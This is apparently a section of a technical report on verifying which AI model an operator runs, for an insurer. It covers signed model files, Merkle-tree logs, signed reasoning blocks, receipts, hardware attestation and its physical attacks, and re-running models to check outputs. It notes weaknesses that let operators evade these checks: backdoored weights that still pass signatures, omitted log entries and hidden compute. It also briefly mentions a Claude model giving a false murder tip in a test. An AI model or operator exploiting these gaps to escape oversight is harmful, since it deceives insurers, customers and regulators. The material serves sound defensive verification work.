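Sharif's trust scores would put small operators at a disadvantage. A new agent can earn up to 30 points for the strength of its evidence, 15 for model provenance and 15 for checks on its code. The remaining 40 are for the organisation's reputation and the agent's past record. A start-up with neither would begin with at most 60 points, however good its software, and Sharif reserves financial operations for agents with 80. It could earn the missing points only through successful work that doesn't involve handling payments. Web Bot Auth is much easier for a newcomer because it needs only a domain and a key. Meunier and Major point out that dedicated internet addresses, by contrast, are expensive and may come with a previous owner's bad reputation.

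## Signed model files and tamper-evident logs

A garage can learn from a certificate which company runs an agent, but the certificate's information about the agent's model is only as reliable as whoever entered it. A developer can give better evidence by signing the model's files, so that anyone who downloads them can check that they match what the developer published. An operator can use some of the same methods to keep a log in which later changes can be detected.

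### How a developer signs a model

A large model is a folder of files. Besides the weights, which usually take up several files, it holds configuration settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A change to any of these can change the replies, so the signature has to cover the whole folder. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for this, called OMS, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works like this:

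1. The developer's software hashes every file in the folder.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest:

```
config.json                  9c1e...
tokenizer.json               77b8...
weights-1-of-2.safetensors   4a7f...
weights-2-of-2.safetensors   d203...
```

3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key, and stores the manifest and signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
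4. Before loading the model, the operator's software hashes its own copies of the files, compares the results with the manifest, and verifies the signature.

If someone alters a model file, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and if they edit the manifest to match, the signature check fails. Hashing takes most of the computation. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is 140 GB, so a processor that hashes 2 GB a second needs 70 seconds to hash it. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models and datasets, therefore concentrates on hashing.

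With OMS, a developer can sign using its company's PKI, a bare key pair, or Sigstore, a public service for signing software. With Sigstore, the developer logs in with an existing account and gets a short-lived certificate for that account, and a public log records the signature. The operator has to specify whose signature it expects, since otherwise a valid signature from a stranger would pass. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes both the signer's identity and the login provider. The developer has no long-term key for a thief to steal, but a thief who takes over the account can sign in the developer's name until someone notices the extra entries in the log.

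The chip maker NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue this way, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, names Google's model hub Kaggle as another adopter. NVIDIA has also extended the format to agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature covers the scripts as well as the instructions because a reviewer has to consider the whole folder.

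A signed model can still have flaws. The signature verifies even if the developer trained a hidden backdoor into the weights. Old versions also keep verifying after the developer has replaced them. The example in NVIDIA's instructions is a Llama model whose version tag ends in "tool-calling-fix", so an earlier version presumably handled tool calls badly. An operator who loaded a signed copy of that earlier version would see no warning.

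### The signed file and the running file

NVIDIA distributes many models inside ready-made serving software called NIM. To verify one under NVIDIA's instructions, the customer looks up which model version NIM uses, downloads a second copy of that version from the catalogue, and runs the check on that copy. A pass shows that the second copy is genuine, but the check doesn't examine the files that NIM loaded. NIM does run its own checksums when it downloads those files.

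Checking the signature is probably enough for a company that runs the software on its own servers and wants to rule out a corrupted download. It gives an insurer less assurance because the operator controls the machines. The operator could verify the genuine files in front of an auditor and serve different ones, or load the genuine files and then apply a LoRA adapter that changes their behaviour. The signature would stay valid either way. Only evidence from the machine itself, such as hardware attestation, can connect the signed files to the running model.

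### A log that shows changes

If the insurer's and operator's logs disagree about a past reply, a tamper-evident log would show whether the operator had edited its entry.

The simplest method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. But to check one old entry against the latest hash, the insurer would need all the entries in between, which could be millions. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

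Real hashes have around 77 digits, but this example gives each log entry a two-digit hash. We combine two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. The first two entries below have hashes 14 and 55, which combine to 27 because 3 × 14 + 7 × 55 = 427.

```
root                     50
                  /             \
halves          53               13
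              /    \           /    \
pairs       27      96       15      24
           /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
entries   14  55  33  71   26  91  47  69
```

Say the operator has published the root, 50, and the insurer wants to confirm that its own request, the third entry, is in the log. The operator sends an **inclusion proof**, which consists of the three hashes 71, 27 and 13. The insurer hashes the entry for itself and gets 33. It then combines 33 with 71 to get 96, 27 with 96 to get 53, and 53 with 13 to get 50, which matches the root. If the operator had altered the entry so that its hash was 38, the same steps would have given 11, 58 and finally 65.

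Now suppose the insurer last looked at the log when it had only its first four entries, and saved the root from that day, 53. To show that it has only added entries since then, the operator sends a **consistency proof**, which here is a single hash, 13. The insurer combines its saved 53 with 13 and gets 50, so the old four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. With this toy rule, a cheat could try all 100 possible numbers until one fitted, but a real hash function makes that search infeasible.

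The proof needs more hashes when the old entries don't fill exactly half of the tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven, where the proof needs four hashes. Both kinds of proof stay short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. In a log of 10 million entries, an inclusion proof has at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design by Crosby and Wallach that needed about 3 KB of proof for 80 million events.

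### How public logs expose false certificates

Certificate Transparency, specified by Laurie and colleagues, applies these trees to website certificates. When a certificate authority issues a certificate, it submits a copy to a public log. The log's software checks that the certificate leads back to an accepted root authority, which keeps out junk, and returns a signed timestamp. The timestamp commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time. Browsers can refuse any certificate without this timestamp.

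An authority can still issue a false certificate, but a company that watches the logs for its own domain can spot it. The company can then ask the authority to revoke the certificate, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the authority. The log has to keep the whole chain of certificates, so a false certificate can be traced to the authority that issued it.

The timestamp can also serve as evidence against the log's operator. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later ask for an inclusion proof, and an operator who can't produce one has broken a signed commitment.

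This system works well partly because someone has a strong interest in each entry. Google, for example, looks for certificates in its name. Few people would have a similar reason to read an AI operator's log, and most of its contents are too private to publish.

### Logs of replies and agent actions

Several recent designs deal with the privacy problem by logging hashes instead of contents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) keeps the full details of each tool call separate from a short record, which holds a sequence number, the time, the name of the tool, a hash of the details and a hash of the previous record. It groups the records into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and links the trees' roots in a second chain. It publishes only one value per batch, on a blockchain. An operator that dropped a whole batch would break the second chain. Anyone allowed to read the records can still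 see which tools an agent used and when.

*Janus* (2026) also signs events in groups, because signing each one would slow the agent down. When the operator changes its signing key, the log records the change in an entry signed with the old key, so an auditor who has the log and the first public key can check the whole log offline.

Other designs record changes that ordinary logs tend to hide. *MemLineage* (2026) covers what an agent remembers between tasks. Deleting a memory adds a signed entry about the deletion and leaves the original entry in the log. This prevents anyone from removing a memory unnoticed, but it conflicts with a customer's request to erase personal data. *VCT* (2026) covers chat transcripts, and treats an edited question, a regenerated reply or a deleted conversation as a change that the system must prove it made correctly. If a claims handler regenerated a reply nine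 times and kept the one that justified refusing a claim, VCT's record would show the nine regenerations, whereas an ordinary transcript would show only one question and one answer.

### Unaltered logs can still be false

All these designs protect entries only after they have been logged. If an operator never logs a request, the omission leaves no gap in the tree or the sequence numbers. The operator can also log the request under the wrong model name. Every inclusion and consistency proof would still pass. *Janus* builds on earlier research into logs that can survive a compromised logger, but does not implement that defence.

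An operator can also keep two internally consistent logs and show one to the insurer and the other to a regulator. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log operator could do this in Certificate Transparency, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Independent witnesses can make this kind of deception much harder. A witness fetches each new root, checks the consistency proof against the last root it signed, and signs the new one if the proof holds. Suppose there are three witnesses, and the insurer and regulator accept only roots that at least two have signed. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the operator would need at least one witness to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), an IETF draft for website certificates, similarly has other organisations check that a certificate authority is running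 its log correctly and add their signatures to the authority's. These organisations can also keep their own copies of the log.

Publishing the roots on a blockchain also helps, because everyone can see the same values. Another option is to build an append-only memory into the small part of a computer that the rest of its security depends on. *Right to History* cites work by Chun and colleagues that did this with an overhead of about 4%. None of these measures forces an operator to log a request, or to log it truthfully, so someone outside also needs to keep their own record.

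### What commercial services already sign

Some AI services already sign parts of their output, though for a different purpose. When a Claude model reasons before it replies, Anthropic's service returns a "thinking block" with a field called signature. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer sends it back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's software checks that Claude produced it, then restores the reasoning. For newer models, the software also checks that the customer hasn't changed the system prompt, the tools or the earlier messages, and may reject the request if they have.

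The signature lets Anthropic recognise its own model's reasoning, but the insurer can't use it to prove much to anyone else. The insurer can't read the field, and the only check Anthropic describes is to send the block back to Anthropic. A court that relied on this check would be taking Anthropic's word. For some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, a block works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, and Anthropic's software drops it elsewhere without an error message. For these models, an outside expert couldn't repeat the check from an unlinked account.

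Similarly, Google's *Thought signatures* explains that Gemini 3 attaches an encrypted record of its thinking to tool calls, and that the next request fails if the customer leaves it out. If the model calls several tools at once, only the first call carries the record. Google also documents two dummy values that skip the check, for customers who bring in a conversation from another model, so a conversation that Google's software accepts may contain tool calls that Gemini never made.

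Ansari found signatures of this kind at two of the four companies in the study, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI checks the structure of tool calls but doesn't sign them, and Amazon's cloud service logs calls without signing each one. None of the four issues a certificate that ties a whole reply to the input and weights that produced it.

### Receipts for customers

Several 2026 proposals would give customers signatures they can check themselves. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), the server ends each request with a signed receipt that covers the reply's hash and length, and the bill. The customer hashes the reply it received, compares the result with the hash in the receipt, and checks the charge. The signing key comes from attested hardware, so the receipt depends on that hardware too. Such a receipt would have helped customers of the relays that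 reported thousands of unexplained input tokens.

For an agent, it matters most that nobody changes its actions in transit. In *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), the provider signs a hash of the customer's request and a hash of the tool calls in the reply. The agent's software carries out a call only if both hashes match its own. If a relay changed the account number on a €1,740 payment to a garage, the hashes would differ and the payment wouldn't go out. Honest relays often reorder fields or change the spacing, so the software first puts the tool calls into a standard form. The signature doesn't cover ordinary text, so a relay could still rewrite the advice that a claims handler reads.

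*AEX* (2026) proposes attaching signed statements to responses more generally, with the provider, a trusted gateway or secure hardware as the signer. Developers still need to agree on how customers find the right keys and on shared tests for different implementations. *AEX* classes these as engineering and standardisation tasks rather than open cryptographic questions. Providers must also be willing to issue signed statements that could later be used as evidence against them.

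Receipts can reveal missing log entries, as signed timestamps do for certificates. The insurer keeps its receipts, picks some at random, and asks the operator for an inclusion proof for each. If the operator has left 1% of the insurer's requests out of the log, a check of 300 receipts has a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. If the operator has left out a single request among 10 million, random checks will almost certainly miss it.

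Like any signed statement, a receipt can be false, for example by naming a model that the operator didn't run.

Receipts also work only if a customer holds them. Claude Haiku 4.5's false murder tip came from one of Anthropic's own tests, so no customer would have had a receipt to compare with Anthropic's log.

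## Hardware that reports which software it is running

A receipt can be false because the operator's own software writes it. With remote attestation, the processor itself reports which software started on it and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer built in and the operator can't normally access.

The report would be of little use if the operator could change the software afterward. The software therefore runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a computation from the machine's operator. The operator still controls everything else on the machine, but the processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that no software can read.

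### One check from start to finish

The IETF's architecture for remote attestation, known as RATS, has three main roles. The attester is the machine that reports on itself, the verifier checks the report, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. Here, the operator's server is the attester and the insurer is the relying party. The insurer can also act as the verifier, or use a service it trusts.

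1. The operator starts a TEE on its server. The processor hashes the code as it loads and keeps the result, called a measurement, in a protected register.
2. The software inside the TEE makes a new key pair for encrypted connections. The private key never leaves the TEE.
3. The insurer's software sends a fresh random number.
4. The processor puts the measurement, the random number and a hash of the TEE's public key into a report, and signs it.
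5. The verifier follows the signing key's certificates up to the manufacturer's root. It checks that the random number is the one the insurer sent, that the measurement matches an approved value, and that the processor's own low-level software has no known security flaws.
6. If everything passes, the insurer encrypts its claims so that only the holder of the TEE's private key can read them.

IBM's *Beyond bits and bytes* describes much the same exchange for Intel processors, in which the relying party releases its secrets only at the end. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) points out that the evidence is only as reliable as the TEE, the list of approved values and the manufacturer's own systems.

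Attestation has a clear advantage over outside tests because it checks the connection that carries the insurer's real claims. In an outside test, the operator can recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Every other customer can also use attestation to check its own connection.

The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta left the number out of an early version of Private Processing, which runs AI features such as message summaries for WhatsApp. Anyone who had broken into one TEE could have kept presenting its report to WhatsApp users indefinitely. Before launch, Meta added a random value from each user's connection.

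Tying the report to the connection is harder. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who examined seven methods. None prevented an attack in which the client checks a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. The flaw affected Meta's service among others. An IETF working group is now writing a standard, using formal verification, a mathematical check of a protocol's design. Until the standard is ready, a valid report is good evidence that the right software is running in some genuine TEE, but weaker evidence that the insurer is connected to that TEE.

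### How the weights get into the report

A server loads its software in stages, so the processor updates the measurement at each stage. It combines the register's current value with the hash of the next component and stores the result. Using the two-digit toy hash from the log example (3 times the left number plus 7 times the right, keeping the last two digits), the register might change like this:

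```
component            its hash    register afterwards
(start)                                  00
firmware                21               47
operating system        35               86
inference software      62               92
model manifest          23               37
```

The insurer expects the register to end at 37. If the operator loads a different model, whose manifest has the hash 58, the register ends at 82. Software can add to the register but can't set it back without a restart, so a program can't erase the evidence of what loaded before it.

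Because the weights are so large, the processor usually measures only a small starting image, and the software in that image then fetches the weights. That software can hash the weights and add the result to the register, as above. Alternatively, the image can contain the expected hash and load only weights that match it, so that the first measurement covers the weights indirectly.

Developers who worry about theft can also encrypt the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the TEE receives the developer's key only after attestation succeeds. The software then decrypts the weights inside the TEE's protected memory. This protects the developer from the operator, but the insurer can use it to confirm which model is running only if the software can't also load a different one.

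The hash has to cover the weights in the form the model uses. Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that software may hash them too early. For example, the operator's software might hash the full-size files and then compress them to four bits per weight to save memory. The report would then show the hash of the full-size model while customers got replies from the compressed one. Someone could spot this by reading the source code, but not by only comparing hashes.

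### Joining CPUs and GPUs

GPUs do most of the arithmetic for large models, but the CPU loads the model and handles the requests, so both need protection. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from the hypervisor, the software the operator uses to run virtual machines. Intel's older SGX protects only selected parts of an application, so developers have to adapt their programs to it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server chips and concentrate on TDX.

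The GPU has its own signing key, fused into the chip at the factory, and produces its own report. Software in the protected virtual machine fetches that report and sets up an encrypted link to the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the CPU's and GPU's evidence together against a list of known-good values. An insurer that uses this service relies on NVIDIA both for the GPU's key and for the check.

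NVIDIA's Blackwell systems can extend the protection to eight GPUs in one machine by encrypting the traffic between them. Some models are still too large. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2,000 GB, while eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips have about 1,460 GB of usable memory. The operator has to split such a model between machines, each with its own report, and encrypt the traffic between them too. The insurer connects to only one machine, so the software there has to check the others on the insurer's behalf.

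Running even a smaller model may involve several machines. Juraj Bednar, who writes software for using the AI service Venice privately, traced the path of a prompt in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026). A gateway decrypts the prompt and passes it to a router, which passes it to a machine with a GPU. Each has its own attestation, and Bednar could verify the chain as far as the second hop. If the model also calls an outside search engine or database, whatever it sends there leaves the protected area.

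### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the performance of the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and off.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, a model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
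| Eight GPUs, the same model | About 3% |
| One GPU, a common serving program as shipped | 35–39% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |

The delay comes from encrypting the messages between chips, particularly the CPU's instructions to the GPU. The GPU's arithmetic runs at its normal speed. A test program that imitated a language model sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation. Protection added at least 12 microseconds to each instruction, or about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured increase was larger, from 2.6 milliseconds per step to 6.4. When the program recorded all the instructions once and sent them as a single batch, protection added only 4% to the time.

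When several GPUs work together, they also have to encrypt the data they send one another. Batching doesn't reduce this overhead, so eight GPUs lose more speed than four. Training also slows down more because the GPUs exchange much more data.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA, which reports speeds of up to 98% of normal, sells the chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports worse results. With two small models on the older H100 chip, it found a delay that users would notice and a steady loss of throughput. It advises operators to measure each model separately rather than assume one figure for all. Measurements are also easy to get wrong. An early run by Asad and Grunseid showed a 16% loss on a workload that really loses 2%, because previous tests had left the GPU in a bad state.

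These figures exclude the time needed for attestation itself, which normally happens only once, when the machine starts. Asad and Grunseid also did not measure models that run across several machines. For a model that fits on one machine, a 3% loss means about three extra machines for every hundred, so cost alone is a weak reason not to offer attestation.

### What outsiders can check about services in use

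The insurer needs to know which software the measurement in a report corresponds to. Ideally, the operator publishes the software's source code and anyone can compile it into a program with the same hash (a reproducible build). Without a reproducible build, an outsider can tell that the software hasn't changed since an earlier report, but not that it matches the published code.

Apple, Google and Meta all run consumer AI services in TEEs. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* compares how much they publish and shows that none had reached this standard by late 2025.

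| Service | Who designs the chips | What outsiders get | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Copies of the released software, and source code for some parts | Rebuild all of it from source |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google, for its AI chips | A summary of an audit by NCC Group | Read the source code |
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | Trail of Bits' audit report, and a public log of authorised machines | Rebuild all of it from source |

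The second column matters because attestation is supposed to let people rely on the chip maker when they don't trust the operator. Apple is both the operator and the chip maker, so a user who suspects Apple of reading their requests gains little from an Apple chip's signature and depends more on researchers who inspect the published software. Deceiving Meta's users in the same way would require help from AMD or NVIDIA, or a flaw in the system.

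Trail of Bits found 28 flaws before launch, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some of its settings after the processor had taken the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have added malicious code without changing the report. In another, WhatsApp's check relied on the processor firmware to report how up to date it was, which compromised firmware could have faked. The check now uses a certificate signed by AMD. Meta fully fixed 16 of the flaws, partly fixed four, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. The auditors attributed the flaws to the implementation rather than to the idea of a TEE, but they expect other companies to make the same mistakes.

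Smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice publish more of their code and market attestation as their main selling point. In *Private Inference*, Phala tells customers to check the report on their own computers before sending a prompt. Customers still have to know what the measurement covers. Bednar found that the gateway Venice relies on, which Phala operates, assembled its program each time it started. The report therefore didn't identify the exact code that would read the prompts.

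In autumn 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for attempts to use the secrets. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the gateway OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. Attackers had broken into a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the leak if Phala had used it properly.

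A researcher known as KTibow found a different gap at Venice. Its encrypted requests include an unencrypted key for the TEE to use when encrypting its answer, so an insider at Venice could swap in another key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews had missed this, including one by Miller and two by Bednar. Open code has helped outsiders find problems, but nobody was assigned to look for them. Miller knows of only one professional audit of any of this software, a 2025 review of a framework that all three companies build on.

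### Whether the leading APIs offer attested inference

Ansari's review of documentation saved on 22 May 2026 found no attested inference in the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Amazon. Google and Amazon rent out TEEs, but customers who called Gemini or a model on Amazon's Bedrock service couldn't get a report on the machine that answered. Ansari attributed this to product decisions, since the technology already existed.

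In August, OpenAI promised eligible customers that it would not keep their prompts or replies (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026), but gave them no way to check. On 25 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of companies was testing Private Inference, which runs models in isolated hardware. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) describes this as a closed test with no date for a wider launch. OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design or the price, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. It isn't publicly known whether the hardware's reports to customers identify the model's weights.

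Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, have published a design for confidential inference. Irregular explains that the cloud company hosting the model must assure both the model's owner and the customer that nobody, including the cloud company itself, can access their confidential data. The design is research, not a product. As far as public announcements show, the insurer still couldn't buy attested replies through the ordinary API of any of the four companies in early December 2026.

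It could get them elsewhere. Cohere, a Canadian developer, added the technology to its Model Vault service in September. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish all of the software that runs the service so auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. Microsoft's Azure has a service that comes closer to what the insurer wants. According to Bicakci, the service runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model, the inference software and the system prompt it has approved.

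Most of these services promise privacy rather than the use of a particular model. To show that nobody can read a prompt, the operator needs to prove what its software does with data, but it may leave itself free to change the model's weights. The insurer would have to ask for a report that covers both the software and the weights.

### What can change after start-up

In early November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's TEEs for up to three days. The hardware worked as designed, and its measurement correctly identified the serving software that NEAR AI had installed. The attacker got in through a flaw in that software, so a report signed during the attack would presumably have looked the same as one signed the week before.

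This is possible because the measurement describes what the machine loaded, while the machine's state keeps changing. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) states that attestation certifies what software is on a device but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards. This matters even if nobody breaks in. If the operator keeps its system prompt in an outside database, it can edit the prompt on 3 July and the insurer's report will still match the one from 1 July. The same is true if the operator changes a feature switch, or if an agent builds up memories from one task to the next.

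Operators can narrow the gap by leaving out whatever could alter the system later. A server that only runs a model doesn't need remote login or a tool for installing software. Gloria Z describes how the company Tinfoil includes a configuration file in the measurement, along with a small program that runs first and enforces the file's requirements. The program also collects the GPUs' reports and adds them to the CPU's. These steps don't fix flaws in the approved software, so the verifier also has to stop accepting a version as soon as someone finds a flaw in it.

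A stronger method, which Kiri and colleagues call proof of execution, ties the report to a single run of a program. The verifier sends a random number and specifies the program to run. The hardware monitors the run, aborts if anything interferes, and signs a statement covering the random number, the program, its input and its output. They built this for cheap microcontrollers, where it added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to each inference. The method also assumes that a small core of trusted code has no flaws, which is more plausible for a microcontroller than for a server with eight GPUs.

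Bicakci proposes something similar for agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. For each application, the TEE signs a record containing hashes of the original document and of the cleaned-up text that the model read, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the output. The insurer could ask for such a record for each claim. If a customer appealed in October, the insurer could use the record to show which model had read the claim in July and that nobody had altered the reply since. Bicakci cautions that this would not make the decision fair or correct.

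### Physical attacks

A TEE is meant to protect against someone who controls the machine's software. Since 2025, researchers have published several attacks in which the attacker also has physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Access needed | Guarantee lost | Chip makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access to the server | Protection of SGX memory on older Intel servers | Intel: out of scope |
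| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access to the server | Secrecy of data in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and the reliability of NVIDIA GPU reports | Intel: out of scope. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Software control of the server and brief physical access | On Intel TDX, control of the protected machine and the honesty of its reports. More limited on AMD | Both: outside what the product defends against |

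An attack on other companies' chips also affects NVIDIA's GPUs because the GPU's attestation relies on software in the CPU's TEE, the researchers told SecurityWeek. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) restate the companies' positions. A simple software update won't be enough to fix DDRop because the weakness is in the hardware, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

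The chip makers' position makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The cloud company has guards and cameras, and much to lose if an employee tampers with a customer's machine. The position makes less sense for the insurer, because the party it wants to check may own the building. A dishonest operator has all the access these attacks need, and as much time as it likes.

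The insurer could reduce this risk by requiring the operator to rent its servers from an independent cloud company. The operator would then need that company's help to get access to the hardware. The insurer would also need to know that the report came from one of the cloud company's chips, since a valid signature doesn't show where a chip is. For a similar reason, Meta had to add controls on which processors its service trusts.

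Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious cloud company forge AMD's reports using only software. AMD issued firmware updates to fix it, so verifiers have to reject reports from processors that don't have the latest updates.

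### Trusting the chip maker, and rival states

Every report depends on a manufacturer's root key. Anyone who can use that key to certify a new signing key can produce a valid report for any software, without owning a TEE. Outsiders can't inspect how Intel, AMD or NVIDIA make their chips or guard their keys. An insurer will probably accept this risk, because a chip maker has little to gain from helping an operator cheat on a claims contract and would risk its whole business by doing so.

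Governments can't assume the same of each other. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit what their largest data centres run, and to prove compliance by attestation. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so Chinese inspectors would have to believe that the US government would never press these companies to certify a false report. American inspectors would trust the keys more, but China would hold the machines they were checking, and its well-funded laboratories could try the physical attacks above. If China used its own chips, the Americans would also have to trust a Chinese root key. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on chip makers from one country is probably unacceptable in a treaty.

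One remedy would be to require signatures from chips made in two countries, so that a forger would need help from both. Another is to publish the designs of the security components, as the OpenTitan and Caliptra projects do, so that each side can look for hidden weaknesses, though neither could easily confirm that the factory had followed the design. A chip can also derive its key from tiny random variations in its silicon, so the manufacturer would not have to create the key and fuse it in.

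Even if every chip reported accurately, a treaty inspector would have a problem that the insurer doesn't, because the insurer cares only about the machine that handles its claims, while the inspector wants to know about everything in the data centre. An operator can run an approved model in one TEE and something forbidden in another on the same machine, and the first TEE's report won't cover the second.

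An operator could reach a treaty's computing limit with a small hidden share of a data centre's capacity. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator diverted 1% of that capacity, or 10¹⁷ operations a second, it could complete 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. That total is a strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To catch this, inspectors would need to account for all the computing at the site, for example by comparing its electricity use and network traffic with the work that the attested machines reported.

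## Checking outputs by running the model again

Attestation shows which software a machine started with, but the verifier has to rely on the chip maker for that evidence. A verifier with its own copy of the weights can check an output directly by running the model on the same input and comparing the result with the reply the operator sent.

Zhu and colleagues' test, described earlier, also uses a trusted copy, but it shows only whether replies are typical of the model. Repeating the computation can show whether the model would have produced a particular reply.

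Checking a reply is faster than generating it. A model generates a reply one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. The verifier already has the finished reply, so it can feed the prompt and reply through the model together and get a prediction for every position at once. Using the operator's reply also stops small differences from adding up, because each prediction is based on the text the operator sent. If the verifier generated its own reply, one different token near the start could change everything after it.

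### Why the same model gives different results

Ideally, the verifier would get exactly the same numbers as the operator. It usually doesn't, because computers round after each step, which makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

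A language model does billions of additions for each token. To save time, operators process several customers' requests in one batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies this as the largest source of variation. The insurer's reply can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which the AI company Thinking Machines points out that this happens on ordinary processors as well as GPUs.

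Different chips, software versions and ways of dividing a model between chips also change the order in which numbers are added. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which part processes the insurer's tokens.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different replies.

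Thinking Machines wrote replacements for the small GPU programs, called kernels, that do these sums. Its "batch-invariant" kernels add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A small Qwen model using them gave identical results every time. LMSYS has since added them to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. A verifier could then require an exact match, but only if it used the same type of chip and the same software as the operator. Many operators use several types of chip and their own kernels, so Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still have to allow for some variation.

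### Sharing the random seed

Rounding is only a small part of the variation at ordinary temperatures, where the software deliberately picks tokens at random. Its random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them. Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR, short for "divergence from reference":

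1. The insurer sends its request with a seed.
2. For each possible next token, the operator's software takes the model's raw score and adds a random number from the seed, multiplied by the temperature. It picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), which ensures that each token comes up as often as the model's probabilities require.
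3. The verifier computes its own raw scores and adds the same random numbers.
4. The verifier subtracts the total of the operator's token from the highest total. The result is the divergence:

divergence = highest total − total for the operator's token

5. The verifier caps extreme values, averages the divergence over many tokens, and compares the average with those from runs it knows to be honest.

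Suppose the next word in a reply about a claim is either "approve" or "refuse", and the temperature is 1.

| Token | Verifier's raw score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| refuse | 4.60 | 0.90 | 5.50 |

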